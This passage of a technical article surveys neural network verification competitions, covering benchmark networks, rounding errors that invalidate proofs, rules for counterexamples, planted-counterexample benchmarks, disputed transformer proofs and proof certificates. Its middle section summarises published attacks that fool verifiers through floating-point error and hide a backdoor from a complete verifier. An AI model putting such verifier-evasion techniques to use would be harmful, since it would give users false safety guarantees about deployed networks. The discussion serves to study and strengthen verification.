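ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers, has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks in the competition. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of patches, and the verifier has to relax a softmax and products for each weight. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the image, with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation is an affine map, so it causes no loss of precision.

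Many vision models in use are much smaller than DINOv3, especially those that run inside cameras or cars. The larger CIFAR-100 network is closer to these, since its architecture is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard small classifier. But ResNet-18 normally processes images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-100 image.

The benchmark networks also differ from most deployed vision models in how they were trained. Developers trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN bounds, and the transformers and the YOLO network mainly on adversarial examples. Most developers of ordinary vision models train for accuracy alone. The CNN7 experiments showed that training can decide whether a verifier succeeds on a given architecture, so a proof for a benchmark network doesn't imply that verifiers can handle a deployed network of the same size.

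Some current vision models answer questions about an image in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, and two differently worded answers can both be correct. Local robustness compares the score of one label with the scores of the other labels, so it does not directly apply to these models. Before a verifier could prove anything about their answers, someone would have to define mathematically which answers count as the same.

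### An industrial case from aviation

The best-documented industrial benchmark in the competition comes from Collins Aerospace and concerns aircraft maintenance. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, from a time series of sensor measurements. An airline could use the estimate to replace parts when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. The networks are convolutional, although their inputs are not images, and they have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs.

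Collins Aerospace proposed three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays close to its original value when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when the inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
- **If-then:** the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Seven tools solved all 62 instances in 2026, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The proofs guarantee the networks' behaviour on the specified input ranges. Most of these guarantees are local, because the robustness and monotonicity properties apply around measurements drawn at random from a test set. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific set of readings for which the estimate violates a requirement.

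The company presents the benchmark as a realistic use case for future aircraft systems. It argues that authorities will require strong evidence before they approve neural networks for safety-critical functions, and that checking correctness and robustness helps show that a network has no unintended functions. It supports this with a 2023 report on formal methods that it wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

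The nearest equivalent for images is the runway detector that Durand and colleagues tested. They proved its answer stable for 16% of test images under camera movements of 10 centimetres, whereas the competition tools settled every instance for the maintenance networks. The two results concern different properties, but the maintenance networks have far fewer inputs, and a robustness property changes at most 16 of them, while a moving camera changes most of the pixels.

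Engineers can now use some of these verifiers without working with research code. Since MATLAB R2026a, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* has shown how to run α,β-CROWN on ONNX and VNN-LIB files through an official interface. The example verifies the small collision-avoidance networks, not an image classifier.

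## Whether a verdict can be trusted

A verifier's "sat" verdict comes with an image that anyone can check, but an "unsat" verdict usually comes with no evidence. Without evidence, users have to trust the code that computed the bounds and split the problem, any outside solver it called, and the processor's arithmetic. Soundness theorems in research papers apply to algorithms, so they do not rule out programming errors.

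### How rounding breaks a proof

Computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits and rounds after every operation. The order of the operations therefore matters. The number 16,777,217 has no 32-bit representation, so

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, both results are 1, and many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with real numbers.

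The same effect can invalidate the proof for the original two-pixel network. Suppose somebody rewrites score A as 0.04 + h1 + K − K, where K is 1,048,576. With real numbers, A still wins by at least 0.04. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near K are 0.125 apart, so a program that adds from left to right rounds 0.04 + K to K, and subtracting K leaves 0. Both scores are then 0 for about 61% of the square, and a tie is a counterexample under the property file. A verifier that cancels the two constants first, or calculates with 64 bits, still returns unsat.

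Ordinary training is unlikely to produce constants like these, and the usual rounding errors are much smaller. For a sum of 3,072 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard worst-case error is about 0.02% of the sum of the products' absolute values. Errors of this size change a label only when the margin is close to zero, but an attacker can look for such cases or create them.

Jia and Rinard did both in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). For trained networks, they adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched the region for an image that the network misclassified when run. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier computed wrong bounds. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used very large and very small weights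 to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier. Adding a little noise to the weights exposed this backdoor, but Zombori and colleagues expected other attacks could get around the defence.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the 2025 competition, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness for their tool without restriction and ran it on the machine without a graphics processor, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026 they switched to a machine with a graphics processor, and their description in the report by Ladner and colleagues limits the claim to calculations on ordinary processors.

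A verifier that rounds carefully can still be wrong about the deployed network, because that network rounds too. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, where the bounds contain the exact real-valued output, from practical soundness, where they contain whatever the deployed network computes. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

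In the rewritten two-pixel network, for example, outward rounding gives score A a range from 0 to 0.125 at the centre of the square if the verifier adds in the same order and with the same precision as the deployed program. This range contains the deployed value, 0. If the verifier cancels the constants first, its range contains only 0.04 and numbers extremely close to it, so it misses the deployed value. Both calculations are theoretically sound, but the second gives a false guarantee for the deployed program.

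Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences in order or precision and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The attacks require control over the network's weights, so they matter most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. For an engineer's own network, the more likely problem is an image whose margin is close to the rounding error. Requiring a margin larger than a worst-case estimate of that error would remove this risk, but the estimate has to cover every order in which the hardware might add the numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that achieving practical soundness takes much more computation than achieving theoretical soundness.

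### The network in the proof and the network in use

The verified network and the program that runs can differ in more than rounding. The verifier also works on the exported ONNX file instead of the trained network. In their 2025 overview, Cordeiro and colleagues see two acceptable ways to close this gap, which are to verify the program that actually runs or to prove that guarantees for the verified network extend to its implementation. They treat the second as a goal that nobody has reached.

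The meaning of an ONNX file also depends on the version of its opset, the set of operator definitions it uses, which is recorded in the file. Roy and colleagues tie the meaning of a VNN-LIB 2.0 query to that opset. They recommend recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions for every verification task, which people sometimes forget to do. If a query uses several networks with different opsets, the verifier should currently stop with an error.

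Deployment can change the network again after the export. Software that prepares a network for a phone or a car may merge layers, reorder sums or store the weights in 8 bits. A proof for the 32-bit file does not cover the 8-bit copy, even if both give the same labels on a test set. Engineers would have to verify the copy or prove that it agrees with the original throughout the region.

### When a counterexample counts

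Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025, some tools returned counterexamples with missing outputs, or with outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers ignored all the stated outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. For example, if each pixel in the two-pixel network with the tripled weight ranges from 0.416 to 0.584, the difference d is at most 0.168, the margin is at least 0.004, and the property is true. With an input tolerance of 0.001, the pixels could be 0.585 and 0.415, so the difference would be 0.17 and the two scores would tie. One tool could prove the original property while another returned a counterexample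 to the relaxed one, and the organisers could have to accept both.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs, so every pixel of a counterexample has to lie within the bounds in the property file. The organisers run the image through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor and then compare the outputs with the property:

- If the outputs satisfy the counterexample condition exactly, the sat verdict is correct, and any tool that returned unsat loses points.
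- If they miss the condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the organisers use the separate label "correct with tolerance". The tool receives full points, but its counterexample cannot refute another tool's unsat verdict.

Two tools can therefore still receive full points for opposite answers, but only when the computed outputs come within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also involves rounding, so a different processor or software version could change the result for a borderline image. Using the same software each time makes the competition's decision reproducible, but it does not establish what the network would compute in exact arithmetic.

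The SAT ReLU benchmark consists almost entirely of borderline cases. In the construction described earlier, a counterexample must make one output exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, so any rounding error can invalidate it. The benchmark was generated from 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so every correct verdict was known in advance. The simple baseline SuperSimple received 14 penalties on this benchmark, and CORA received one. CORA proved all 50 true properties, so its penalty must concern a network that has a counterexample.

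### Planted counterexamples

Verification benchmarks rarely include known answers. If one tool returns unsat for a hard problem and nobody can find a counterexample, the verdict may reflect a real advance or a bug. SoundnessBench addresses this with networks trained to have counterexamples at known positions.

To plant a counterexample, researchers choose a perturbation close to the edge of the permitted region and train the network to misclassify the resulting image. They also attack the network during training and teach it to correctly classify the images that the attacks find. The planted counterexample remains, but the slopes that an attack follows no longer lead to it. The two-pixel network with the tripled weight has a similar structure. An unsat verdict for a region with a planted counterexample is certainly wrong.

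The original 2024 paper reported false proofs by three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. For the 2026 competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of the benchmark with two networks and 60 instances, some with planted counterexamples. The table shows the results of the seven tools that Ladner and colleagues list.

| Tool | Proofs | Valid counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
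| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples only with projected gradient descent and found none, so the training did hide them from that attack. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found most of the counterexamples, which suggests that stronger searches can still find them.

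The organisers penalise both false proofs and sat verdicts without a valid counterexample, so a penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof. Agate, for instance, received 955 penalties in the regular track, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN received credit for 14 proofs and 45 counterexamples, which leaves one instance. NeuralSAT's 14 accepted proofs must all be among the 15 instances outside those 45, so at least seven of its eight penalties were on instances with a valid counterexample. On those instances, NeuralSAT either returned a false proof or returned sat with an image that was not a valid counterexample. The published totals do not show which error caused these penalties or α,β-CROWN's single penalty.

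PyRAT made no errors on SoundnessBench, which is good evidence that it is sound but not proof. It gave no definite answer on 39 of the 60 instances, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. The benchmark can show that a verifier is unsound, but a verifier that passes may still make errors on other problems.

### Two hundred proofs for vision transformers

The competition accepts an unsat verdict, with or without a proof, unless somebody presents a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and returns unsat if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer openly calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them in 2026. On the benchmark with generated road scenes, it received credit for nine, one more than any other tool, but it also received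 two penalties.

This rule matters most for the vision transformer benchmark. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. No tool found a counterexample, so the organisers accepted all 200 of ACT's verdicts.

That agreement is very weak evidence, because the filtering described earlier had left little that could expose a false claim. A program that returned unsat for every problem without examining it would have received the same score. The benchmark comes with a warning that this version may not reveal soundness problems, and it refers readers to the SoundnessBench paper, which also covers vision transformers.

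ACT's other results give some reason for doubt. It proved 35 instances on the CIFAR-100 networks, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, and two on CORA's fully connected networks, compared with 25. A method could handle attention unusually well and still be weak on convolutional networks, but this would need an explanation. ACT also received seven penalties on the benchmark with slanted digits. Since it proved all 64 true properties there, these penalties must all concern instances that have a counterexample. At least two of its three penalties on the aircraft networks concern properties that other tools proved, so in those cases ACT must have returned sat without a valid counterexample. Its developers did not enter it in SoundnessBench.

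ACT's transformer verdicts may still be correct, even if its reasoning contained an error. The attack used for filtering had failed on all of these images, and the perturbations are only one brightness step in size, so most or even all of the 200 properties may be true. The competition report cites web pages accessed in October 2026, so it was still being edited more than two months after the organisers presented the results, and it lists the 200 proofs without a correction.

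A single valid counterexample would refute the claim. If no counterexample exists, researchers need to examine the bounds themselves. ACT already does this by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing the values inside it with the computed bounds. In the original two-pixel network, a faulty verifier might compute an upper bound of 0.05 for h2. Running the image (0.6, 0.4) gives h2 = 0.1, which exposes the error. Such checks need little computation and can find bugs that never lead to a wrong verdict. But they test only the sampled inputs, so a full check needs a record of the proof.

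### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate is a record of why no counterexample exists, written so that a small, separate program can check it. The user then has to trust the checker instead of the much larger verifier.

For a ReLU network, the certificate can follow the branch-and-bound tree. In the two-pixel network, one split on d = x1 − x2 completes the proof. If d ≥ 0, the first neuron gives h1 = d, and a counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

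- 0.04 + d − h2 ≤ 0, because A does not win
- h2 − 0.5d ≤ 0, from the upper line of the second neuron's triangle
- −d ≤ 0, from the split

Adding the first two inequalities and half of the third cancels d and h2 and leaves 0.04 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 0.5. If d ≤ 0, both neurons are inactive, and the first condition alone becomes 0.04 ≤ 0.

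Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. It also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that each relaxation is valid. In this example, it would check that the second neuron's input stays between −0.1 and 0.1 when d lies between 0 and 0.2.

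Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). In tests on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced a certificate in almost all cases, with little additional running time. The first program for checking these certificates was ordinary software and could itself contain errors, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023). Imandra let them use exact arithmetic and prove mathematical facts on which the checker depends.

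Larger networks need a different approach because verifiers often replace them with smaller abstract networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the certificate into a proof that the property holds for the abstract network and a proof that the abstract network covers the behaviour of the original. Existing tools could already produce the first proof, and the paper proposes a method for producing the second. The paper describes this work as preliminary.

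Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026) addresses branch-and-bound verifiers such as their NeuralSAT. The verifier records its tree of cases, and a separate checker confirms that each final case contains no counterexample. The checker doesn't have to search for good splits, but its work still grows with the number of cases.

Storage can also become a problem. A certificate with one 32-bit multiplier per neuron and case would take about 1.3 gigabytes for 32,768 neurons and 10,000 cases. Verifiers that bound cases in large batches would have to save the multipliers instead of discarding them. Because the multipliers are rounded, the terms may not quite cancel in exact arithmetic, but an exact checker can still accept the proof if the remaining error is smaller than the margin.

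Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates for unsat verdicts as a long-term goal of the competition, and cite these three lines of work on proof production. They also plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where a benchmark has them. A certificate needs a precise statement of what it proves, and Roy and colleagues list VNN-LIB 1.0's lack of semantics among the obstacles to developing certificates. Version 2.0 defines the query's semantics, but the checker still has to interpret the ONNX file correctly.

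A certificate in exact arithmetic would also not account for rounding in the deployed network. Certificates would at least settle whether ACT has proofs for the disputed transformer verdicts. They would have to justify the bounds on softmax and on products of uncertain values as well as the linear steps, but the method for Marabou was designed for piecewise linear networks.
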